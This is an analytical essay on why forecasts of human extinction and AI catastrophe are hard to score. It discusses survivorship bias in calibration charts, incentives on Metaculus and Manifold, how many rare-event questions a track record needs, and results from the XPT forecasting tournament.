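A calibration chart groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. Survivors can only record "no" for an extinction question, so including one can only lower that frequency. If Grace gives 10% to 80 ordinary events and eight of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated on those events. If she also gives 10% to 20 extinction questions, survivors will see a chart in which eight of 100 events happened, and she will seem to exaggerate. If she had given those 20 questions 0% instead, the chart would have shown no error.

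A leaderboard that adds up scores also counts the same evidence more than once when several questions cover the same risk. People on forecasting sites often ask about extinction by different dates or in slightly different words, and the fact that humans are still here settles many of these questions at once. If Grace gave 10% on 20 versions of the same question about the same decade, adding up her scores would give evidence of 8 to 1 against her, when the real figure would be about 1.11 to 1.

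Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes a related problem in ordinary forecasting. If supermarket managers check only the items that sold nothing on a given day, they will find that every forecast was too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts will fail this check. Tichy's remedy is to group the items by forecast and look at average sales in each group. This works for a shop that has a record of every item, but not for extinction questions, where every recorded outcome is a "no" however the forecasts are grouped.

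A good record on other subjects also doesn't rule out errors of this size. Manifold, a site where people trade on the answers to questions, says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That is accurate enough to be useful for an election, but a 1% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance differ by less than one point.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, which asks its users for probabilities instead of running a market, has questions about both extinction and smaller catastrophes. In November 2025, the forecast was 1% on jzima's question about human extinction by 2100, which had about 1,700 forecasters. The forecast was 35% on Tamay's (2018) question about whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within five years, also by 2100. That question belongs to the Ragnarök series, which covers the possible causes and severity of such a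 collapse.

The site's other forecasts can explain most of the gap between 35% and 1%, which at first looks like the effect of missing scores. Metaculus users gave a 27% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe if one happened. In an earlier forecast, they gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. They also gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, which is about 5% of the present total. Multiplying these three numbers by the original 35% gives a chance of extinction through AI of about 1%. Other causes would add a little more.

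This is only a rough check, since different people answered each question at different times. The 22% forecast came from only 44 people, and nobody could score it after a "yes" either. If users understated it, the product would be too low as well.

Other forecasts on the site are harder to reconcile. In October 2025, users answering a question by lbiii (2024) gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. That is twice the probability users gave to extinction from all causes combined. The two forecasts are consistent only if some people survive in at least half of the cases where AI reduces the population that far, which would be strange to expect. However, the 2% came from 76 people, so differences in who answered could explain the gap as easily as differences in incentives.

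Users have noticed the incentive. A reply to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post about the Ragnarök series, quoted a half-joking Metaculus comment that recommended giving extinction the lowest possible probability, because forecasters would earn points if humanity survived and nobody would be left to care if it didn't. The person who quoted it thought that some forecasters took such advice seriously, and warned readers not to defer to Metaculus on these questions.

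Another participant estimated how little the strategy would earn. They gave Metaculus a 6% chance of still existing in 2100, a typical user a 1% chance of being alive then, and that user perhaps a 15% chance of still caring about the points. Together, these put the chance of enjoying the reward at roughly one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh it.

The reply is convincing for 2100, but it also means that the score gives users almost no reason to think hard about the question, because an honest forecast and a careless one score about the same. The participant conceded that the incentive could matter more over shorter periods. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers the five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. It closes in 2036, when most of its 142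 forecasters can expect to be alive to collect their points. Their forecast in October 2025 was 2%.

### The Manifold markets

On Manifold, people use play money called mana to buy "yes" shares, which pay out if an event happens, or "no" shares, which pay out if it doesn't. The price of a "yes" share is the market's estimate of the probability. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, which is the usual argument for trusting markets.

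The argument fails for extinction because a "yes" share can't make anyone richer. A Manifold market on whether humanity will go extinct before 2030 resolves "no" if even one human is alive on January 1, 2030. The market's creator, jack, said it should resolve "yes" if no humans were alive, but couldn't promise that anyone would resolve it that way. The rules count only biological humans, so jack pointed out that people who had uploaded their minds to computers could still collect on a "yes". Apart from such cases, "no" wins in every outcome where traders could use their winnings.

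This should drive the price of "yes" toward zero, but it often doesn't. In June 2026, "yes" stood at 14% in James Dillard's 814-trader market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, and at 12% in a similar market by James Bills with a 2060 deadline. The long wait is probably the reason. A trader who buys "no" for 86 mana in Dillard's market will receive 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. Almost any other successful trade would pay better, so few people have a reason to push the price of "yes" down. Nobody can profit at the deadline by pushing it up either.

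A price like this mostly shows what traders feel like saying. Scrooge McDuck wrote in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", since people with more play money have more influence on the result.

To get around this problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, opened a market on AI wiping out humanity by 2030 that closes in 2027 without an answer. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, traders can keep any profits from price changes before then, so someone who expects others to become more worried can buy "yes" and sell it later. The price was 13%, compared with 5% in an ordinary market for the same year.

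Those prices are consistent with ordinary markets understating the risk, but they can't show by how much. According to the same post, Yudkowsky's market may attract people who share his views. Its traders are also betting on what others will think in 2027, so they could profit from widespread alarm even if it turned out to be mistaken.

### Tournaments and deliberately skewed scores

Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy by asking many people the same questions, often about events within about a year. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called these tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", which includes extinction and comparable permanent disasters. They described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Organizers can score short-run questions strictly, but those questions may have little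 to do with extinction. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act.

Karger and colleagues recommended using both kinds of question and linking them. In one illustration, forecasters predict whether AI will do well on a software engineering test by 2030, then whether annual growth in the world economy will exceed 15% by 2045, then whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Organizers can score the early steps, and in a good set of steps each answer makes a large difference to the final forecast. They acknowledged that nobody knew how quickly the connection between early events and later risks would fade.

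Their diagnosis is mostly about delay, which is a different problem from a missing outcome. A forecaster who has to wait until 2070 for a score has little reason to make an effort, but also no reason to bias the forecast up or down. If a "yes" will never be scored, the forecaster has a reason to bias the forecast toward zero, even when the deadline is next year.

This also affects Karger and colleagues' advice on scoring rules. Some researchers want rules that penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates have worse consequences. Karger and colleagues think such rules would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility, and that policymakers should allow for the stakes after receiving an unbiased forecast. They prefer the logarithmic rule because it is proper and more sensitive to very small probabilities. That reasoning is sound when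 somebody will record either outcome. But on an extinction question only "no" can be recorded, so an ordinary proper rule is already skewed toward underestimates, and the logarithmic rule loses most of its extra sensitivity.

In principle, organizers could correct for unscored "yes" outcomes by multiplying the score for a "yes" by 1/*q*. If survivors would score only one "yes" in ten, each of those scores would count ten times, and a forecaster who believed 10% would do best by reporting 10%. But this works only if the weight matches what the forecaster believes about *q*. With a weight of ten, a forecaster who believes 10% but thinks survivors would score half of all "yes" outcomes would do best by reporting 36%, while one who thinks they would score only one in 100 would do best by reporting 1.1%. If *q* is zero, no weight can fix the problem because no "yes" is ever scored.

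Decision markets face the same obstacle. Traders forecast the results of several possible actions and a decision maker then picks one, so nobody finds out what the others would have done. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that earlier designs get honest forecasts by giving every action, even a bad one, some chance of being chosen at random. Those chances can be very small, but the rewards then vary enormously and the decision maker risks large losses. The problem is worse for extinction forecasts, because no organizer can arrange even a small chance of scoring them after an extinction.

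### Leaving the questions out, or changing them

The simplest remedy is to collect forecasts of extinction but leave them out of scores, calibration charts and leaderboards. Forecasters then gain nothing by misreporting their probabilities or by working to improve them, so the result is a survey whose value depends on how much the respondents know and care. Some organizers instead pay forecasters for something the organizers can check sooner, such as how well forecasters predict each other's answers.

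Readers would lose little evidence if sites left the questions out of their rankings, since a single "no" moves the odds between Grace and Hugo by only 11%. The sites could still publish the forecasts and show how much survival favors one over another. Readers would see the 1.11 to 1 ratio without a ranking that was bound to put Hugo above Grace because only "no" could be recorded.

Scrooge McDuck has instead opened markets on AI disasters with smaller death tolls, after which most traders would be alive to collect. Deaths from plagues and wars follow a rough pattern in which larger disasters are rarer but much deadlier, and Scrooge McDuck expects something similar for AI. If so, prices for disasters of several sizes would give some idea of the risk of the largest. So far, few people have traded in these markets. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a price of 55% for an AI disaster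 that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% for one that kills at least 10,000, although the deadlier disaster can't be the more likely one.

The approach also assumes that AI disasters come in a range of sizes. Some people expect AI to cause a few accidents and then kill everyone at once, with little in between. Scrooge McDuck doubts they have enough evidence to be so sure. If they are right, however, markets on medium-sized disasters would resolve "no" until everyone died.

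Even a question about mass death can distort forecasts if some outcomes would leave nobody to score it. Iris and Leo both give a 10% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Iris thinks half of such catastrophes would leave people able to score the forecast, while Leo thinks only one in ten would. To get the best score, Iris should report 5.3% and Leo 1.1%. Readers would think Leo is much less worried, although he gives the same chance of catastrophe and expects it to be worse.

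Organizers can remove this distortion by asking a conditional question, such as whether AI will have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050 if anyone is around to score the answer. Iris's honest answer is then 5.3% and Leo's is 1.1%, and neither gains by giving a different one. Manifold users already write markets like this, such as *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* That market is void if humanity has not survived, which is fair because it concerns only the worlds where humanity has.

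Readers can easily mistake a forecast conditional on survival for a forecast of the risk itself. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk to assume in 2023* is a market whose creator plans to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The price was 38%. Suppose a trader thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and that experts in 2100 will know which. Out of 100 worlds of each kind, 10 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safer ones would survive to hold the poll. The average answer across the surviving worlds would be 18%, so the trader should bid 18% while believing the risk is 50%.

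A conditional question leaves out more for some hazards than for others. In September 2023, according to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Metaculus forecasters gave nuclear war a 2.86% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.06% chance of reducing the population by 95% or more. By these forecasts, a nuclear catastrophe would almost certainly leave many survivors. For AI the figures were 6.16% and 3.39%, implying that a catastrophe would more likely than not kill almost everyone.

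## How many rare-event forecasts a track record needs

People survive coups, bank failures and large earthquakes, so they can check who predicted them. Forecasts of these events are still hard to judge, because someone who answers 100 questions about one-in-a-thousand events will usually see none of them happen.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can greatly overestimate tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large consequences, without the error ever showing, because the events are so rare. A forecaster could do well on everyday questions and still give 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million. They think no scoring rule penalizes this adequately.

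### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event 1%.

F is defined to be the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

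The numbers are so large because luck affects the scores far more than the difference in skill does. G is wrong on only one question in 100, and then by less than a percentage point. On the other 99, both forecasters give the true probability, but their scores still depend on what happens. They answer different questions, so their luck differs. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

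If *ε* is G's lowest forecast, F's average lead over all questions is proportional to *ε*² under the logarithmic rule and *ε*³ under the Brier rule. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, so it is roughly 1/*ε*⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier rule. If *ε* is 0.01, that is about 10⁸ and 10¹² questions.

### Giving them the same questions

The result depends heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. To see how much, let *d* be F's average lead per question and *s* the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, which measures how widely that difference varies from question to question. The number of questions that gives F a 95% chance of being ahead is about

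(1.645 × *s* / *d*)²

where 1.645 comes from the normal curve.

For an event with a true probability *p* below 1%, F's expected lead under the logarithmic rule is

*p* ln(*p*/0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.99)

This averages about 0.0025 for probabilities between 0 and 1%. Only one question in 100 falls in that range, so over all questions *d* is 0.000025.

When F and G answer different questions, their scores are unrelated. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The formula then gives about 2 billion questions each, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because their estimate leaves out constant factors.

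When F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99 out of 100 and get identical scores, so on those questions their luck cancels exactly. The standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.71 to about 0.005, and the number of questions falls to about 108,000. If every question concerns an event below 1%, *d* is 0.0025 and *s* is 0.05, so about 1,100 are enough. The same steps for the Brier rule give the last column:

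| Questions F and G answer | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| The same questions, all probabilities | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

When the shared luck is removed, the Brier rule's enormous disadvantage disappears. The smallest figures are slightly too low because they rely on a normal approximation, which fits poorly when so few of the events happen. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic rule gives about 1,400 questions below 1%.

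With 1,400 questions, we can judge G's forecasts without comparing them to F's. G's forecasts imply that 14 of the events will happen, but on average only seven will.

So exaggeration of tail risk is detectable in principle, though Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are closer to the truth for most public figures' records. A company head and a professor who both give a p(doom) have rarely answered even ten of the same questions about rare events. Comparing forecasters on shared questions, as Metaculus does with its Peer score, removes much of the luck, but it would still require many independent rare events. A thousand questions about bank failures in a single financial crisis might amount to only a few independent tests.

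Earthquake scientists have such a supply. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* describes experiments in which competing models give probabilities for the same small areas over the same period. The paper recommends putting a confidence interval around the difference between two models' scores, and not ranking the models if the data can't distinguish them. One of its examples uses a probability of 0.1%, comparable to what scientists had estimated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck. By the formula above, telling a correct forecast of 0.1% from a mistaken 0.2% would take about 14,000 shared questions.

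Large exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of about 300 independent questions and none resolves "yes", the rule of three makes this strong evidence that the forecasts were too high. The number of questions needed grows tenfold for every tenfold drop in probability, so no realistic number could check a forecast of one in a million.

Statisticians find a similar limit when they score forecasts of quantities, such as the size of a flood. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports that the most popular scoring rule for such forecasts can't distinguish between forecasts that treat extremes differently, and that Brehmer and Strokorb extended this result to all proper scoring rules in 2019. Two forecasts can disagree about the most extreme outcomes and still have almost equal expected scores.

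### Which rare events resemble an AI catastrophe

The test would catch G because G never goes below 1% for any kind of event. It would miss someone who rates coups and earthquakes accurately but exaggerates only the danger from AI. A good record on other rare events is therefore useful only to the extent that forecasting them takes the same skills as forecasting AI catastrophe.

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they want to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well this works. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to the next one. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%. Politics is harder because one event can fit several reference classes. For a Greek exit from the euro, Tetlock has suggested failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes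 of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor put AI extinction well beyond all of these. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

People who judge forecasters face the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record would not make us expect aliens, because nothing suggests that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting alien landings.

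The alien example is a limited objection because its forecaster offers no evidence, whereas many people who forecast AI catastrophe give reasons that others can examine. A good track record can't replace those reasons, but it might justify a little more trust in how the forecaster weighed them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and forecasters have sometimes managed to forecast events that had no close precedent. Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 2022. Published commentary in that period ranged from predictions that there would be no invasion to President Biden's remark that one was a distinct possibility. Russia invaded on February 24. This is some evidence that a crowd can make sense of conflicting information, but it is only one event, and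 war is a much more familiar danger than a takeover by AI.

A reader who commented on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would be a mistake if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. That principle is about who has to justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think that one in a million is a better estimate than 10%, because a forecaster who says one in a million has no better reference class.

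The reference-class argument is strongest against one part of a typical forecast. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance might believe that dangerously capable systems have a 50% chance of arriving within the forecast period and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, so a record of such predictions could support or undermine the 50% estimate. It would be much weaker evidence about the 20%, which depends on how people and AI systems behave in a situation nobody has seen.

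### Decades of looking wrong

Rarity can also make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose that every year Nora correctly gives some disaster a 2% chance, and Tom gives it 0%. More likely than not, 34 years will pass without the disaster, and Tom will have the better score throughout under any proper scoring rule. Someone choosing between them near the end of their careers would probably choose Tom.

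After 34 quiet years, the likelihood ratio favors Tom's forecast over Nora's by only 2 to 1. If he had said 0.01% instead of zero, a disaster in the next year would favor Nora's forecast by 200 to 1, which would easily outweigh the quiet years.

Nora would get much less credit under Brier scoring. In the year of the disaster, her penalty is 0.9604 and Tom's is 1, so she gains only about 0.04 on him. She loses 0.0004 to him in each quiet year, so if more than 99 quiet years come before the disaster, Tom still has the better total score after it.

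*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* shows that this is an example of a general property of the Brier score. On average, a forecast of zero scores better than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.3% will tend to score worse than a forecast of zero. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that this conflicts with what most people mean by a good forecast, because a forecaster who gives a rare event a low probability has roughly understood it, while one who says zero has missed it.

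Economists call a version of Nora's predicament the peso problem. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding asset values* (2000) explains that prices can reflect the possibility of an unlikely but extreme outcome, which can make financial markets look flawed when they are not.

The term "peso problem" comes from Mexico, which kept the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than 20 years. During that time, Mexican banks paid noticeably higher interest than comparable American banks. Savers who insisted on the extra interest as compensation for a possible devaluation appeared to be wrong year after year, because no devaluation came. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell 46%. Milton Friedman is usually credited with the explanation that the extra interest had been payment for this risk. A 5% annual chance of a 46% fall would justify about 2.3 percentage points of extra interest.

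The peso's fall showed that the savers' fear was reasonable, but not that they had the odds right. A single devaluation after 21 quiet years favors a forecast of 5% a year over one of 2% by only 1.3 to 1. The peso problem is also an easy excuse, since anyone who exaggerates a danger can say that it hasn't arrived yet. The savers did see the peso fall in 1976, but if the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to see Nora overtake Tom.

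### Whether the logarithmic rule pushes forecasts up

Narayanan and Kapoor expect scoring to push estimates up because forecasters like Tom risk an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. That penalty can't affect forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to impose it.

On scorable questions, forecasters do best to report the average of the probabilities they think plausible, which can be far above the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability for an event is between one in 100,000 and one in ten, with each tenfold range within that span equally likely. The median is 0.1%, but the average is about 1.1% because the highest probabilities contribute most to it.

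The average is a better forecast than the middle figure. If the forecaster faced 1,000 events like this and was right about the range, about 11 would happen, rather than the one implied by the middle figure. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that the middle figure may still be closer to what we intuitively mean by a person's true belief.

Forecasters might still pick up a habit of avoiding zero on ordinary questions and carry it over to questions about extinction. That could inflate their extinction estimates even though the scoring rule gives them no reason to raise them.

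### Asking for odds instead of percentages

All of these calculations assume that a forecaster who says 1% means something different from one who says 0.001%. Many people may not have beliefs that precise. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as the one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

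For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Differences between groups of forecasters look small by comparison. In the tournament itself, the median expert gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, a ratio of about eight to one.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant suspected that people asked for a percentage stay close to the 1 to 99 range. Another thought the very rare examples had pulled the answers down, and proposed telling the two explanations apart by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group more common examples as odds.

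An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be weaker among the tournament's forecasters, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could matter. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%.

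Research on health risks at first seems to point the other way. *1-in-X bias* describes five experiments in which 975 adults judged their risk of catching a disease. A risk written as "1 in 100" seemed higher to them than the same risk written as, for example, "10 in 1,000", and the difference affected their decisions. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) reports the same bias in a series of small experiments, both for COVID-19 and for the much less familiar anaplasma infection. Participants also found "1 in X" easier to picture than the equivalent ratio with larger numbers.

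These results are compatible with the institute's survey. In the health experiments, people were given a number and judged how large it seemed, while in the survey they started from their level of concern and chose a number. If "1 in 100" feels alarming, someone who is only slightly worried will choose a larger X in "1 in X", which means a lower probability. The bias could explain part of the drop in the survey, though the effects in the health experiments were far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

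Researchers could test which format produces better forecasts by asking about the same rare, independent events in both formats and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. Suppose people gave each of 150 events a 2% chance when asked for percentages and a 1 in 30 million chance when asked for odds. If none of the events happened, the results would favor the odds format by about 20 to 1. If even one happened, they would strongly favor the percentage format.

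## Whether short-run accuracy shows who is right about AI catastrophe

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but people can check how well the same forecaster predicted test results, prices and other events of the next few years. If people who do well on such questions also tend to be right about catastrophe, their short-run scores would help us decide whom to believe. The XPT collected both kinds of forecast from the same people in 2022. Three years later, enough of the short-run questions had resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to compare people's accuracy on them with their forecasts of catastrophe.

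### The tournament

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, and the rest worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general. The experts were volunteers whom the institute recruited through research organizations, universities, and advertisements on blogs and Twitter, so they may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

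The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed questions with three horizons: under three years, ten years, and 30 years or more. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate groups, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. After a second round of debate, everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

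The institute offered prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. It rewarded accuracy on questions up to 2030, and for later dates it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, as Hadshar explains. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
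| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. A single median for both groups would be close to the superforecasters' figure because the institute recruited more of them.

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the nearest date, the end of 2030, but waiting until then will not show which group is right. If humans are still here, their survival will favor the superforecasters' forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 to 1.

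Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

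The extreme long-range forecasts only weakly support this explanation, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from later systems would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. The mistake about other people's views is harder to excuse, since participants had months to find out what those views were. Some participants have offered a more mundane explanation for the lack of movement, which is that many were tired by the time superforecasters and experts met, and nobody had to post in the forum.

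### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (September 2025) reported on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. It found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

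Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth asked when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened:

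| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' forecast. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, and a forecaster who missed it would get all four wrong. It is safer to treat them as little more than one surprise, which favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

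The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

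The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their success on AI may come partly from specialists' tendency to expect their own field to move quickly. Specialists have not always been more accurate on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and experts underestimated it even more.

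Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

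### Which questions resolve early

The 38 questions are not a fair sample of the 172. A question can resolve within three years only if it has an early deadline and asks about something people measure, such as a test score or a price. The questions that matter most for extinction are about how people and very capable AI systems would behave over decades, and none of those has resolved.

Early results also favor people who expect little to happen. The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. On improbable events, someone who always says 0% will usually score better than someone who gives the correct low probability, just as Tom outscored Nora.

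The near tie between experts and superforecasters therefore depends partly on which questions the institute asked. Twice as many questions about AI benchmarks would have helped the experts, and more questions about hydrogen and carbon capture would have helped the superforecasters. Nobody knows which mixture would best test the skills needed to forecast an AI catastrophe.

### Accuracy and opinions about extinction

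The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. It describes all the correlation coefficients as "close to zero", and none was statistically significant. It concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

A correlation of zero in a small group doesn't prove that there is no relationship. For a study of *n* people to have an 80% chance of finding a correlation that is significant at the usual 5% level, the true correlation has to be about 2.8/√*n* or larger. A slightly more exact formula gives these figures:

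| People compared | Smallest correlation the comparison would usually find |
|---|---|
| All 169 participants | 0.21 |
| 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts | 0.26 |
| 29 AI experts alone | 0.50 |

If the true correlation were 0.1, a study of 169 people would miss it about three times in four.

A missed correlation would matter more if opinions varied more widely. Suppose that one standard deviation in people's risk estimates is a factor of ten. With a correlation of 0.2, the estimate of someone whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average would typically differ from the average participant's by a factor of about 1.6, which is far too little to explain an eightfold gap.

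The real relationship between forecasting skill and risk estimates could be stronger than the measured one, because a score on 38 overlapping questions is a rough measure of skill. If participants' scores on these questions had a correlation of only 0.25 with their scores on another 38 of the same kind, random error would halve the measured correlation, and a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. The institute might well have missed a correlation that small.

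Selection could also have hidden a relationship. Superforecasters had earned that title through accuracy, and the institute had screened the experts for expertise, so there were few bad forecasters to compare with the good ones. Similarly, a basketball coach who studied only professional players might find little connection between height and points scored, even though height strongly affects who becomes a professional.

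Forecasting accuracy reflects skill as well as luck. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* finds that psychological traits help predict who will do well in forecasting competitions when there are few past results. As results accumulate, past performance becomes the better predictor. But this finding concerns later questions in the same kind of competition, so it leaves open whether the skill extends to forecasting extinction.

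The XPT data can't directly show whether short-run forecasting skill extends to questions about extinction, because the institute compared short-run accuracy with opinions about extinction, and nobody knows which of those opinions are accurate. If the skill did extend that far, we might expect the better forecasters to lean toward the right answer, whichever it is. They did not lean noticeably either way. This is some evidence that the skill does not carry over, but we would see the same result if the better forecasters lacked the information to do better than anyone else on this subject.

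Giving more weight to the participants with the best short-run scores would leave the overall estimate of AI risk roughly unchanged. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and the more accurate participants were no less worried than the others, so these data do not support preferring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% on the grounds that they have better records.

### Fast progress and danger

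The superforecasters' poor results on AI have led some people to dismiss their low estimates of extinction risk. This would be reasonable if the estimates were low mainly because superforecasters expected AI to advance slowly. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much that expectation mattered, because respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as cheap AI that either can fully replace human labor or transforms the world as much.

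| Median estimate among those who answered | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

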